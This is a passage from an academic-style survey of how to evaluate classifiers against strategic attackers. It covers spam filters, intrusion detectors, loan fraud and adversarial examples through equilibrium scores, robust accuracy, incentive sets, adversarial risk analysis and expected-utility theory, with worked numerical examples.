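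The filter's utility kept alternating between two values. The spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail. Soon so much spam contains those words that the filter stops counting them as evidence of legitimate mail, and the spammer switches to others. The abandoned words then appear mostly in legitimate mail again, so they become useful to him again. The adversary-aware filter beat naive Bayes in every round, but its exact score depends on the round in which the evaluator stops.

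One way to avoid this problem is to look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither party gains by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that their game has one in a special case, where each alteration either costs one unit or is impossible. They did not use it to score filters. Finding it requires knowing the probability of every possible message, and the general game has too many strategies to search. They also thought it "highly unrealistic" to assume that the opponent plays optimally.

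### Equilibrium performance as a score

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues nevertheless propose judging a classifier by its performance at equilibrium. Their game has a leader and a follower, which makes it a *Stackelberg game*. The adversary moves first by choosing a transformation $T$ of his attacks. The learner sees the transformed attacks and retrains, which produces the classifier $h_T$ with the lowest expected misclassification cost. The learner's payoff is the negative of that cost. The adversary's payoff is his expected profit from the attacks that get through:

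$$G(T)=\int_{h_T \text{ passes } x} g(T,x)\,b_T(x)\,dx$$

Here $b_T(x)$ is the distribution of the transformed attacks and $g(T,x)$ is the profit from an attack that gets through, which falls as the transformation becomes more drastic. The adversary knows that the learner will retrain, so he chooses the $T$ with the highest $G(T)$. The learner's error rate or misclassification cost at that $T$ is the classifier's *equilibrium performance*.

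An attribute that separates attacks from harmless inputs well at first may be a poor choice at equilibrium. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues compare three attributes, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Attacks and harmless inputs are equally common, both kinds of error are weighted equally, and an unaltered attack that gets through gives the adversary a utility of 1. The initial error rates below are calculated from these distributions.

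| Attribute | Mean, harmless | Mean, attacks | Profit lost per unit of change | Initial error | Equilibrium error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

$X_3$ is the best attribute before the adversary adapts and the worst afterward, because he can change it for free. $X_1$ is so expensive to change that its error rate stays about the same, but it never separated the two classes very well. $X_2$ has the lowest error at equilibrium.

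The equilibrium error also depends on which transformations the evaluator allows. In this example the adversary can only multiply an attribute by a constant. If he multiplies $X_3$ by a quarter, the attacks have the same mean as harmless inputs but a much narrower spread, which the classifier can partly detect. If he could subtract 3 instead, his attacks would match harmless inputs exactly, and the error would be 0.5.

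A simulation with five attributes had similar results. Of the ten possible pairs of attributes, one had the second-lowest initial error, 0.023, but the highest error at the approximate equilibrium, 0.297. That is close to the 0.30 that would result from passing everything. The pair with the lowest error at equilibrium, 0.125, had a higher initial error than the first pair, at 0.077.

The learner's error costs affect how many attacks the adversary disguises. In another example, 80% of inputs are attacks, and a warning sign such as a blacklisted address appears in 80% of attacks and 10% of harmless inputs. If blocking a harmless input costs three times as much as missing an attack, the adversary removes the sign from about 59% of the attacks that have it. If he removed it from more, the learner would block everything. If the cost ratio is six, he removes the sign from about 81% of them, and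 the learner's best response is to pass everything. An operator faces the same decision about whether to switch off the filter when attacks are rare, but here the adversary causes it by removing the sign.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also studied 5,850 loan applications from Lending Club, an online lender. The lender checked some of applicants' claims but never verified home ownership, so applicants could lie. The researchers assigned the same cost to accepting a bad loan and rejecting a good one, so accuracy ranks classifiers in the same order as expected utility. A naive Bayes classifier was 89.95% accurate on the original data. When applicants could change any of the 15 attributes for free, its accuracy fell to about 61% (the paper gives both 61.52% and 61.25%).

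In the third scenario, some lies cost the applicant money. Falsely improving a credit score by one band, or any of four measures of existing debt by one level, cost \$500. The classifier was then 72.28% accurate, and costs of \$300, \$400 and \$600 gave similar results. It was still 70.92% accurate when it used only the half of the attributes that performed best after the applicants adapted. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues conclude that the lender need not prepare for the worst case, and that doing so might force it to raise interest rates and lose good borrowers. They suggest running the model again with higher penalties to estimate the effect of a new check, such as verifying home ownership.

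The lending figures are less reliable than they look. Many of the "bad" applications were ones the website listed as removed, which can happen for technical reasons. The researchers made these look worse by cutting the credit score by three bands, tripling two debt measures and dividing income by three. These edits probably made bad applications easier to spot, which would raise the initial accuracy. The researchers also simulated the adaptation, one attribute at a time, with assumed penalties. The study shows how to calculate equilibrium performance from real records, but it doesn't test whether borrowers behave as the model predicts.

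### Who moves first, and who randomises

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues let the learner move last. That suits a lender who can retrain the classifier after seeing a new kind of fraud, but the score leaves out the losses that build up before retraining. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer reverse the order: the e-mail provider chooses a filter, and the spammer responds. This is sensible if spammers can study the filter, but too pessimistic if the provider keeps it secret. Alternatively, each side can choose without knowing the other's choice.

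Changing only the order can change the score. This invented example uses the payoffs in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016). One in five developers in an app store is malicious, and each developer publishes one app. A malicious developer earns 2 from a mildly deceptive app and 6 from an aggressive one, at the store's expense. If the store catches him, he keeps this money but loses 10 in future earnings, which the store gains.

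The store can flag aggressive-looking apps or flag nothing. One in ten honest apps looks aggressive, and each false alarm lowers utility by 10. There are four honest developers for every malicious one, so flagging aggressive-looking apps lowers utility by 4 per malicious developer through false alarms. Flagging every app would lower it by 40. The table shows the utilities per malicious developer.

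| | Mild app | Aggressive app |
|---|---|---|
| Store flags aggressive apps | store −6, developer 2 | store 0, developer −4 |
| Store flags nothing | store −2, developer 2 | store −6, developer 6 |

If the store announces a fixed rule first, the developer picks the app that suits him, and the store gets −6 under either rule. If the developer chooses first and the store can see his choice, he publishes the mild app. The store then flags nothing and gets −2.

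If the store and the developer choose at the same time, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one of them could always do better by switching. In the only equilibrium, both randomise. The store flags aggressive-looking apps 40% of the time, the developer publishes an aggressive app 40% of the time, and the store's expected utility is −3.6.

Randomising also helps a store that must announce its rule first. If it commits to flagging 40% of the time, its expected utility is −3.6 whichever app the developer publishes. The same detector can therefore score −6, −3.6 or −2, so an evaluator comparing two products must assume the same order of moves for both and say whether the operator may randomise.

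Dritsoula and colleagues show that the defender has to randomise in most cases of interest, since an attacker who knows a fixed rule can adjust his attack to it. To do so, she can rank behaviours by how much an attacker would gain from them and flag everything above a randomly drawn threshold. With $n$ possible attack patterns there are $2^n$ possible classifiers, but she needs only $n+1$ of them.

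The probability of each threshold is mostly proportional to the step in the attacker's reward at that point. In the app store, the reward rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and dividing this by the detection cost of 10 gives the 40%. The extra risk of detection then exactly cancels the extra reward, so the attacker gains nothing by being more aggressive. In equilibrium, he mostly imitates honest users, but only those whose behaviour would earn him the most.

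This solution doesn't fit every problem. In the model, an attacker keeps his reward even when he is detected, but a spammer earns nothing from a message that the filter blocks. The penalty for detection must also be the same for every attack, whereas in tax audits the fine usually rises with the amount hidden.

Some games have an equilibrium in which neither side randomises. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer let both sides choose at the same time. The learner picks the weights of a linear filter, and the spammer picks changes to his messages. Each side's cost is a loss that depends on the filter's output, plus a penalty. The learner's penalty keeps the filter simple, and the spammer's limits how far he distorts his messages. They prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if both losses are smooth and convex, one loss rises with the filter's output while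 the other falls, and both penalties are strictly convex. The app store has no such equilibrium because its costs are not smooth. They can jump when an app becomes slightly more aggressive and goes from safe to flagged.

Without a unique equilibrium, the evaluator may not have a single score to report. More seriously, if there are several equilibria and the learner and attacker play strategies from different ones, the learner can do worse than if it had prepared for the most damaging attack. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest reporting the average or the highest error when there are several equilibria.

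Brückner and Scheffer evaluated their filters on two collections of real e-mail, one of 65,000 public messages from 2000 to 2002 and one of 40,000 private messages from 2000 to 2007. They trained each filter on 200 of the 6,000 oldest messages in a collection and tested it on the later ones. The filters designed with an adversary in mind had a significantly higher AUROC than two standard ones. This is some evidence that planning for an adversary helps with future spam, though the spammers were not responding to these filters.

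The same experiments suggest when it is worth giving the two sides separate utilities. In the AUROC test, the filter with separate losses did no better than one that assumed the spammer's loss was the opposite of the learner's. In a second test, the provider paid to store every message it didn't delete, in proportion to file size, while the spammer cared only about delivery. In that test, the filter with separate losses offered the best tradeoff between storage cost and delivered legitimate mail at almost every threshold. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) also studies simultaneous games in which the two sides' objectives need not be opposites.

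### Attackers who don't play the equilibrium

Real attackers make mistakes and have incomplete information, so an evaluator may doubt that they will reach an equilibrium. Even the simulated spammer in the repeated game did not reach one, although he responded optimally to his copy of the filter in every round.

How much this matters depends on whether an attacker's departure from equilibrium can hurt the learner. In a *zero-sum* game, where one party's gain is exactly the other's loss, it can't hurt a learner that plays its equilibrium strategy. Anything the attacker loses by a mistake goes to the learner, so the learner's expected score is at least its equilibrium score.

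In other games, an attacker can make both himself and the learner worse off. In one simulation by Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, the error rate is 0.056 at equilibrium but 0.111 under the most damaging transformation. A profit-seeking adversary would avoid that transformation because it costs him too much, but a saboteur might choose it, as might a spammer whose costs are lower than the evaluator thought. Brückner and Scheffer likewise warn that an equilibrium strategy can do worse than a worst-case strategy against an opponent who will accept losses to cause harm.

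A filter designed for an attacker who adapts can also fail against one who doesn't. Dalvi and colleagues' adversary-aware filter is based on the assumption that the spammer will disguise any message he can profitably disguise. If he sends such a message unaltered, their formula gives it zero probability of being spam, and the filter delivers it. At a penalty of 10 in the added-words test, the filter would deliver the original, unaltered versions of all 387 spam messages that naive Bayes caught. Their experiments did not include a spammer who stopped adapting. An operator could avoid this failure by assuming that some spammers don't adapt.

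Dritsoula and colleagues' equilibrium strategy does better here. Their non-zero-sum game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game, so the defender's strategy also maximises the lowest utility she can get. That is why the store in the example gets −3.6 from both kinds of app. This guarantee holds even if the attacker is irrational or the defender doesn't know what he wants, as long as she knows her own losses and has listed every attack he might use.

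Without such a guarantee, the evaluator can report the equilibrium score, the score on unadapted attacks, and a *worst-case evaluation*, which scores the learner against the most damaging attack in a stated set. The lending study gives all three. A lender who would use the classifier at its worst-case accuracy of 61% doesn't need to know whether applicants play the equilibrium, but one who needs 70% has to find out what lying actually costs applicants or work with a range of possible costs.

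## When the attacker's payoffs are unknown

The lender in the last section knew what its own mistakes cost but had to guess what a lie cost an applicant. Its classifier was about 61% accurate if applicants could lie for free and about 72% accurate if some lies cost them money. An evaluator who doesn't know which is true can score the classifier in three ways. She can assume the worst and report 61%. She can rule out free lying as implausible and report the worst of what remains, 72%. Or she can assign each possibility a probability and report the expected accuracy, which is about 67% if she thinks the two are equally likely.

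Each score can be misleading. The worst case may never happen, the list of plausible attackers may leave out the real one, and the probabilities may be wrong.

### Assuming the worst

Cárdenas and Baras work through a small case in which the attacker controls only the base rate, $p$. An operator has a poor detector, with a detection rate of 0.75 and a false alarm rate of 0.5, and must choose one of four fixed rules for deciding which events to investigate. Both kinds of error cost 1, so her expected cost equals her probability of error.

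| Rule | Probability of error | Error at the worst $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate nothing | $p$ | 1 |
| Investigate when there is an alarm | $0.5 - 0.25p$ | 0.5 |
| Investigate when there is no alarm | $0.5 + 0.25p$ | 0.75 |
| Investigate everything | $1 - p$ | 1 |

Following the alarms guarantees an error rate of at most 0.5. She can do better by ignoring each alarm with probability 1/5. She then investigates 40% of harmless events (four-fifths of 0.5) and 60% of attacks (four-fifths of 0.75). Her error rate is 2/5 on both, so the attacker can't change it by attacking more or less often. She can't guarantee a lower rate, because if he sets $p$ to 2/5, none of the four rules has an error rate below 2/5.

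When attacks are rare, the safe strategy that provides this guarantee makes many more mistakes than doing nothing. If one event in 100 is an attack, an operator who investigates nothing is wrong 1% of the time, while the safe strategy is wrong 40% of the time. The worst-case attacker is also unlikely. Against an operator who follows the alarms, he does the most damage by never attacking, since every alarm is then false, but few intruders would find that worthwhile.

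Cárdenas and Baras distinguish an attacker who wants the opposite of whatever the evaluation measures from one who has his own goal, such as avoiding detection. The 2/5 guarantee is the right score against the first kind, who sometimes exists. Cárdenas and colleagues use the same numbers for a wireless network whose nodes are supposed to forward each other's packets. The operator is trying out monitors that report nodes for dropping packets, and will keep the monitors only if their reports agree. Selfish nodes want the trial to fail, so they want the monitors to be wrong as often as possible.

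### An intruder with limits

Most operators know something about what an intruder can do, even if they don't know what he wants. Cárdenas and colleagues therefore define a bounded intruder, who has three powers:

- He chooses the base rate from a range around the operator's estimate.
- He gets up to a share $\beta$ of his attacks past the detector, whatever its setting.
- He makes up to a share $\alpha$ of harmless events raise false alarms.

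If he uses the last two powers fully, the detector's rates become

$$P_D' = P_D(1-\beta) \qquad\qquad P_{FA}' = P_{FA} + \alpha(1-P_{FA})$$

He also knows the detector's ROC curve, its setting and the operator's costs. He stands for all the attackers together, and $\alpha$ also covers new kinds of harmless behaviour that happen to set off alarms. The *robust expected cost* of a detector is the lowest expected cost that the operator can guarantee against him:

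$$r = \min_{\text{settings}}\ \max_{\text{intruders}}\ E[C]$$

The buyer chooses the detector with the lowest $r$. If the intruder can choose any base rate from 0 to 1, the operator may have to randomise, as in the example above. If the range is narrow, the worst base rate is usually its upper end. The operator can then use the earlier lines of equal cost with that base rate and the worsened ROC curve.

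The buffer-overflow experiment from the first section used this method. Cárdenas and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and assumed that the base rate would not rise and that one harmless run in 10,000 would raise a new false alarm. They chose the 773 threshold, which had a robust cost of 0.052 per program run. Its cost in the operating weeks stayed well below that guaranteed limit.

The choice was closer than it appears. Applying the formula to their figures also gives the rejected threshold, 399, a robust cost of 0.052, within about 0.1% of the chosen threshold's. If they had assumed that 5% of attacks would slip past instead of 10%, they would have kept 399, which would have had a robust cost of 0.045 against 0.047 for the other threshold. In the operating weeks, 399 had a cost of 0.069, which is higher than its supposed worst case even if 10% of attacks slip past. So a worst-case score can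 also be too optimistic if the evaluator sets the limits too tightly. Cárdenas and colleagues concede that the limits are hard to estimate, and that an operator who sets them too loosely may choose a worse setting to guard against an attack that never comes.

### Robust accuracy

The same kind of worst case lies behind the usual score in research on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier err. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attacker makes the most damaging change within some limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel:

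$$1 - E\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(y, f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is its true class, $f$ is the classifier and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes. The loss $\ell$ is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Robust accuracy is therefore an expected utility in a zero-sum game. The learner gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any error, and the attacker gets the reverse. In the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, each alteration reduced the spammer's payoff. Here, the attacker can make any change inside $\Delta$ without penalty, but no others. He also alters every input where he gains by doing so, so the score has no separate base rate for attacks.

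*Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) shows that robust accuracy is also the worst case over every possible attacker utility that depends on the true and predicted classes. An attacker who is satisfied by any error will cause one whenever he can, so no other attacker with the same permitted changes can cause more errors. An evaluator who reports robust accuracy doesn't need to know the attacker's aims but still has to choose $\Delta$.

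This caution lowers accuracy in their measurements of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. They used *adversarial training*, the standard defence, which trains a network on images altered in the most damaging way. The resulting network has a robust accuracy of 45.5%. Its average accuracy is 69.9% against attackers who each want one particular wrong answer for each class, and 58.5% against attackers who accept any of three. When nobody attacks, it is 79.8% accurate, about 13 points below the 93.1% that a network with ordinary training reaches.

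The number of wrong answers an attacker will accept as targets only roughly predicts how dangerous the attacker is. The network's accuracy ranged from 59.8% to 77.3% against single-target attackers, and the most damaging of these did more harm than some attackers with three targets.

### A set of plausible attackers

Ehrenberg and colleagues argue that an evaluator often knows enough to exclude some attackers. A seller on an online marketplace may want a classifier to overrate a product, but has no reason to want it underrated. Someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic gains more from some misreadings than from others. They collect the plausible utilities in a set $U$, which they call an incentive uncertainty set, and look for the classifier that does best against the worst attacker in it:

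$$\min_f\ \max_{u\in U}\ E\big[\ell(y, f(x+\delta_u))\big], \qquad \delta_u = \arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ u\big(y, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The right-hand expression is the change that an attacker with utility $u$ would make for his own benefit. Maximizing over $U$ selects the attacker whose changes cause the most errors. To score a finished classifier, the evaluator leaves out the minimum over $f$. The score is one minus robust accuracy if $U$ contains every possible utility, and the ordinary error rate if $U$ contains only the utility of an attacker who wants nothing. Every other set gives a score between these two.

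Their main experiments use two sets of attackers on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles. Attackers in the first set want an error within the same category, such as a dog labelled as a cat, while those in the second want an error across categories, such as a dog labelled as a truck. Each set includes one attacker who accepts any error of the right kind, and a classifier that withstands this attacker also withstands the others in the set. Training against a whole set therefore takes no more work than adversarial training. The table shows ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

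| Training | No attack | Same-category attackers | Cross-category attackers | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Same-category set | 78.9 | 52.5 | – | 40.7 |
| Cross-category set | 85.1 | – | 73.4 | 33.4 |

Knowing the right set improved results over adversarial training by 2.9 points for same-category attackers and 6.0 for cross-category ones. For cross-category attackers, the gains ranged from 6 to 13 points across three network designs and two collections, the second of which consisted of road sign photographs. The network trained for cross-category attackers also did 5 points better than the adversarially trained one when there was no attack. Adversarial training leaves less room for improvement against same-category attackers because it already concentrates on the easiest errors to cause, which are usually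 between similar things.

The last column shows what happens when the set leaves out the real attacker. If he wants any error, the network trained for the cross-category set is right only 33.4% of the time, 12 points below adversarial training. To limit this risk, Ehrenberg and colleagues took networks trained for a single-target attacker and replaced him with a random one for a share $\varepsilon$ of the training. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.8, the network still beat adversarial training against the attacker it was meant for. Against the worst other single-target attacker, it usually did worse than adversarial training, even if all its training had used random attackers. An evaluator who reports a score for a set should therefore also report robust accuracy, so that the operator can see how much the network's performance depends on the set including the real attacker.

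These experiments refine only the attacker's utility. The learner's loss still treats every error alike, so reading a stop sign as a yield sign counts the same as confusing two speed limits. An evaluator who knows how bad each error is can replace $\ell$ with a loss that reflects this.

### Adversarial risk analysis

With a set of possible attackers, an attacker just inside the set can determine the whole score, while one just outside has no effect on it. *Adversarial risk analysis* replaces the set with probabilities. The learner treats the attacker's utilities and beliefs as random quantities, works out what he would do for each possible combination, and uses the results to predict his behaviour. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, whose adversary-aware filter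 had needed the spammer's exact payoffs. The method has five steps.

1. From mail that nobody has tampered with, the learner estimates the share of spam, $p(+)$, the share of legitimate mail, $p(-)$, and the probability of each message $x$ within each class, $p(x|+)$ and $p(x|-)$.
2. She writes down the spammer's problem. If he makes alteration $a$ and expects the filter to catch the result with probability $q_a$, his expected utility is $q_a\,u_A(\text{caught},a) + (1-q_a)\,u_A(\text{delivered},a)$.
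3. She doesn't know his utilities or $q_a$, so she draws values for them from probability distributions that describe her beliefs.
4. For each draw, she finds the alteration that is best for him. After many draws, the share in which he turns $x$ into $x'$ is her estimate of the probability that he would do so, $\pi(x\to x')$.
5. When a message $x'$ arrives, she adds up the spam messages that could have become $x'$, weighted by these probabilities. She then chooses the verdict $c$ with the highest value of

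$$u_L(c,+)\,p(+)\sum_x \pi(x\to x')\,p(x|+)\ +\ u_L(c,-)\,p(-)\,p(x'|-)$$

The spammer in the last section, who gained 20 from a delivered message and lost 1 per added word, would disguise a message that needed 12 extra words but not one that needed 24. Suppose the learner knows only that his gain is between 10 and 30, with all values equally likely. For her, there is a 90% chance that he would disguise the first message and a 30% chance that he would disguise the second. If she were certain that his gain was 20, the chances would be 100% and 0%, as in the filter of Dalvi and colleagues. That filter therefore delivered the first message if it arrived undisguised, but the uncertain learner has to allow a 10% chance that the spammer would have left it undisguised.

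The spammer's estimate of his chance of being caught, $q_a$, is harder to model than his payoffs. It depends on what he thinks the filter does, which depends on what the learner expects of him, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues stop after one step. They centre his estimate on the learner's probability that the altered message is spam, and let it vary around that value. A wider spread means the learner is less sure what the spammer believes.

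The new filter was tested on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 e-mails, each described by which of 54 words it contains. When the spammer could add one word to each message and both kinds of error counted equally, ordinary naive Bayes was 76% accurate and missed half the spam, while the new filter was 92% accurate and missed 18%. A faster version was also tested on three collections, with a spammer who could add two words.

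| Collection | Filter | Accuracy | Spam missed | Legitimate mail lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Naive Bayes | 72% | 60% | 7% |
| Spambase | Risk analysis | 90% | 19% | 4% |
| Enron-Spam | Naive Bayes | 53% | 100% | 28% |
| Enron-Spam | Risk analysis | 82% | 31% | 13% |
| Ling-Spam | Naive Bayes | 80% | 100% | 4% |
| Ling-Spam | Risk analysis | 96% | 6% | 4% |

The new filter does better in every collection, but accuracy makes it look more useful than it is. Few people would accept a filter that lost 13% of their legitimate mail, or even 4%.

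The method also requires a lot of computation. With no limit on the spammer, each message could have come from any of $2^{54}$ others, and the learner has to simulate the spammer's choice for each one. Limiting the spammer to one or two added words makes this manageable. Sampling half of the possible originals roughly halves the typical running time. In the one-word test, it reduced accuracy only from 92% to 91%.

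### When the probabilities are wrong

In the one-word test, the simulated spammer's payoffs were exactly the averages of the learner's distributions, and those distributions were narrow. The learner's estimate of a delivered message's value to the spammer was 5, give or take about 0.1, so this payoff was almost known.

Naveiro and colleagues tested one kind of mistake, in which the spammer's estimate of his chance of being caught differs from the value the learner expected. They compared their filter, which allows for uncertainty about that estimate, with one that treats the expected value as certain. The two performed similarly when the estimate was close to the expected value and their filter allowed for little uncertainty. As the estimate moved further away, their filter performed better than the other, and its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. Allowing for too much uncertainty reduced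 accuracy when the spammer behaved as expected.

This is good evidence that a spread of beliefs is safer than a single guess. However, the spammer's payoffs stayed the same, and he could still only add words. A learner whose distribution gives zero probability to what the attacker does has the same problem as one whose set excludes that attacker.

The same approach can score any learner, including one that wasn't built with it. The evaluator lists the types of attacker, $\theta_i$, calculates the learner's expected utility against each, and averages:

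$$EU_L = \sum_i p(\theta_i)\,U_L(\theta_i)$$

*Playing to Learn Better* (Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick, 2020) uses a score of this form to choose among several text classifiers, each trained against attacks of a different strength. A type is an attack strength, with unaltered text as the weakest. The utility against each type is the chance of a correct answer times the value of a correct answer, minus a penalty for using that classifier. The penalty is larger for classifiers trained on stronger attacks, so they are worth using only if strong attacks are likely enough. The learner estimates the probability of each type by playing repeatedly against a simulated attacker, so the estimates are only as realistic as the simulation.

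Later work has extended Naveiro and colleagues' method to other classifiers and attacks. The original method requires a model of how likely each message is within each class, which many classifiers don't provide. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) avoids this requirement by simulation. The learner draws an untampered item, simulates what the attacker would do to it, and keeps the draw only if the result resembles the item that arrived. She then averages the classifier's predictions over the originals she kept. If she knows only how the attacker ranks the possible outcomes, she can discard draws of his utilities that contradict the ranking.

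In one of their examples, an ordinary classifier, which ignores the attacker, sorted programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless software with 69% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 53% when the attacker could disguise one of a program's 76 features, and to 42% when he could disguise four.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, assign probabilities directly to the attacks. For example, the learner might assume a mixture of standard attack algorithms with random settings and train on the average result. Adversarial training is the limiting case in which all the probability falls on the worst attack and the learner uses one set of model parameters. They report that training on a spread of attacks can also protect against kinds of attack not used in training.

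With this approach, the evaluator doesn't have to guess the attacker's payoffs, but also can't use the attacker's incentives to predict how he would respond to a new defence, as adversarial risk analysis is designed to do.

Adversarial risk analysis also has uses outside classification. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) simulates a convoy choosing its route through a city during an insurgency. It reports that a traveller has an advantage if she uses adversarial risk analysis with a prior over the type of opponent she faces. The simulated opponent knows all the payoffs and costs, and the paper leaves to later work the case where he must learn them.

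### Accurate attacker models and useful ones

An evaluator with records of past attacks can use them to estimate the attacker's payoffs. An attacker model that predicts those attacks better doesn't always lead to a better defence.

*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in security games. A defender with limited guards decides how often to protect each target, and an attacker who knows those frequencies picks one target. The paper's motivating case is rangers who protect wildlife from poachers.

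An invented example illustrates two of their theorems. There are two targets and one guard, and neither side gains or loses anything if the guard stops the attack. The targets are worth 0.7 and 0.3 to the attacker, but the defender doesn't know this. One model predicts values of 0.8 and 0.2, and another predicts 0.6 and 0.4. Both are wrong by 0.1 on each target, so they are equally accurate by the usual measure, mean squared error.

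Under either model, the defender's best plan is to guard each target in proportion to its estimated value. The attacker then chooses the target with the higher true expected gain. Under the first model, his expected gains are 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the first target and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the second, so he attacks the second. Under the second model, they are 0.28 and 0.18, so he attacks the first.

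| Estimated values | Target attacked | Chance that the attack succeeds | Expected loss if each target is worth 1 to the defender | Expected loss in the zero-sum case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Second | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | First | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

If both targets matter equally to the defender, she loses twice as much with the first model as with the second. If her losses equal the attacker's gains, the first model is slightly better. The ranking depends on what the defender stands to lose, so no accuracy measure based only on the attacker could rank the models correctly in both cases.

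A very inaccurate model of the attacker can still lead to the best possible defence. In an example from Perrault and colleagues, the defender cares equally about three targets, which are worth 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the attacker. If her model estimates these values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0, she splits the guard evenly between the first two targets, which is also the best plan under the true values.

Perrault and colleagues also compared two ways of fitting an attacker model to data. The standard way minimises *cross-entropy*, a measure of how badly the model predicts which targets people attack. Their alternative maximises an estimate of the defender's expected utility. They used records of people playing the attacker in games with 8 or 24 targets, with 30 to 45 attacks in each game. The alternative models predicted the attacks less well, with 2% to 20% higher cross-entropy, but gave the defender higher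 expected utility in most settings. The difference was statistically significant with 24 targets and borderline with 8.

Further simulations suggest why. The alternative models made smaller errors about the targets that contributed most to the defender's utility and larger errors about the others, while the standard models' errors did not depend on a target's importance.

However, nobody played against the new defences. Perrault and colleagues calculated the defender's utility from a model of how the attackers would respond, fitted to the recorded attacks, and that model may be wrong about defences the players never saw. The advantage also depends on how much data the defender has. In the simulations, the standard models caught up as the data increased, because where a model's errors fall matters little when it has almost none.

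## When a single utility can be specified

In the last example, the defender with two targets and one guard needed to know what she could lose at each target to tell which attacker model served her better. Every expected utility so far has required numbers like these for the learner's own outcomes, and we have assumed that the evaluator has them. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved under what conditions a person's preferences can be expressed as such numbers.

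### What the evaluator has to rank

Choosing a detector means choosing a gamble, which is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. "A 2% chance of a breach this year, and otherwise no incident" is a gamble. The evaluator therefore has to rank all the joint outcomes and all the gambles over them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
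- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B for her, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good for her as B.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when she gets C the rest of the time. The same holds for any other chance above zero.

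If her preferences meet all four, each outcome has a utility, and she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. She can choose the zero point and the unit freely, so the operator who picked a setting on the ROC curve needed only the cost ratio $C$.

An evaluator can measure utilities by asking about gambles. Suppose that, to avoid an otherwise certain one-hour outage of the records system, a hospital's security manager would accept up to a 5% chance that someone steals the patient records. The theft is then 20 times as bad for her as the outage.

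Continuity rules out infinitely bad losses. Anyone who runs a network accepts some chance of an intrusion, so the operator of the government network in the first section, which could not tolerate an undetected intrusion, more likely has a very high $C$ than an infinite one. If the operator meant that requirement literally, no reduction in false alarms could justify any extra chance of a miss, which would violate continuity.

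### Outcomes that nobody can rank

Completeness is harder to defend. The hospital's manager may be sure that she would accept a 0.5% chance of a breach to avoid an hour's outage and would refuse any chance above 5%, but have no answer for the chances in between. Her answers imply only that a breach is at least as bad as 20 hours of outage and no worse than 200.

She has to choose one of three settings for a filter that blocks suspicious connections. A stricter setting stops more thefts but locks doctors out of the records more often. The figures below are invented, and the losses are in hours of outage.

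| Setting | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected outage | Loss if a breach equals 20 hours | Loss if a breach equals 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2% | 4 hours | 4.4 | 8 |
| Middle | 6% | 1 hour | 2.2 | 13 |
| Loose | 15% | 0.5 hours | 3.5 | 30.5 |

She can't rank the strict setting against the middle one, but she isn't indifferent between them. If she were, any small improvement to one setting would make her prefer it. Cutting the strict setting's outage by half an hour changes its losses to 3.9 and 7.5, but it is still worse than the middle setting in one column and better in the other.

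Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed what remains of expected utility for someone like her. If her preferences meet the other standard conditions, a set of utilities $U$ represents them, and

$$A \succsim B \iff E[u(A)] \ge E[u(B)] \ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

where $A \succsim B$ means that $A$ is at least as good as $B$. She prefers one option to another only if all her utilities agree. Here they agree that the middle setting is better than the loose one, so she can discard the loose setting, even though it has the shortest outages. They disagree about strict and middle, so she has no preference between those.

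The set needs only the two extreme utilities, which equate a breach with 20 hours and with 200 hours. A utility that equates a breach with 100 hours is a weighted average of these two, so whenever they rank a pair of options the same way, it does too. Dubra and colleagues show that the set is unique apart from changes, such as adding this average, that don't affect the preferences it represents.

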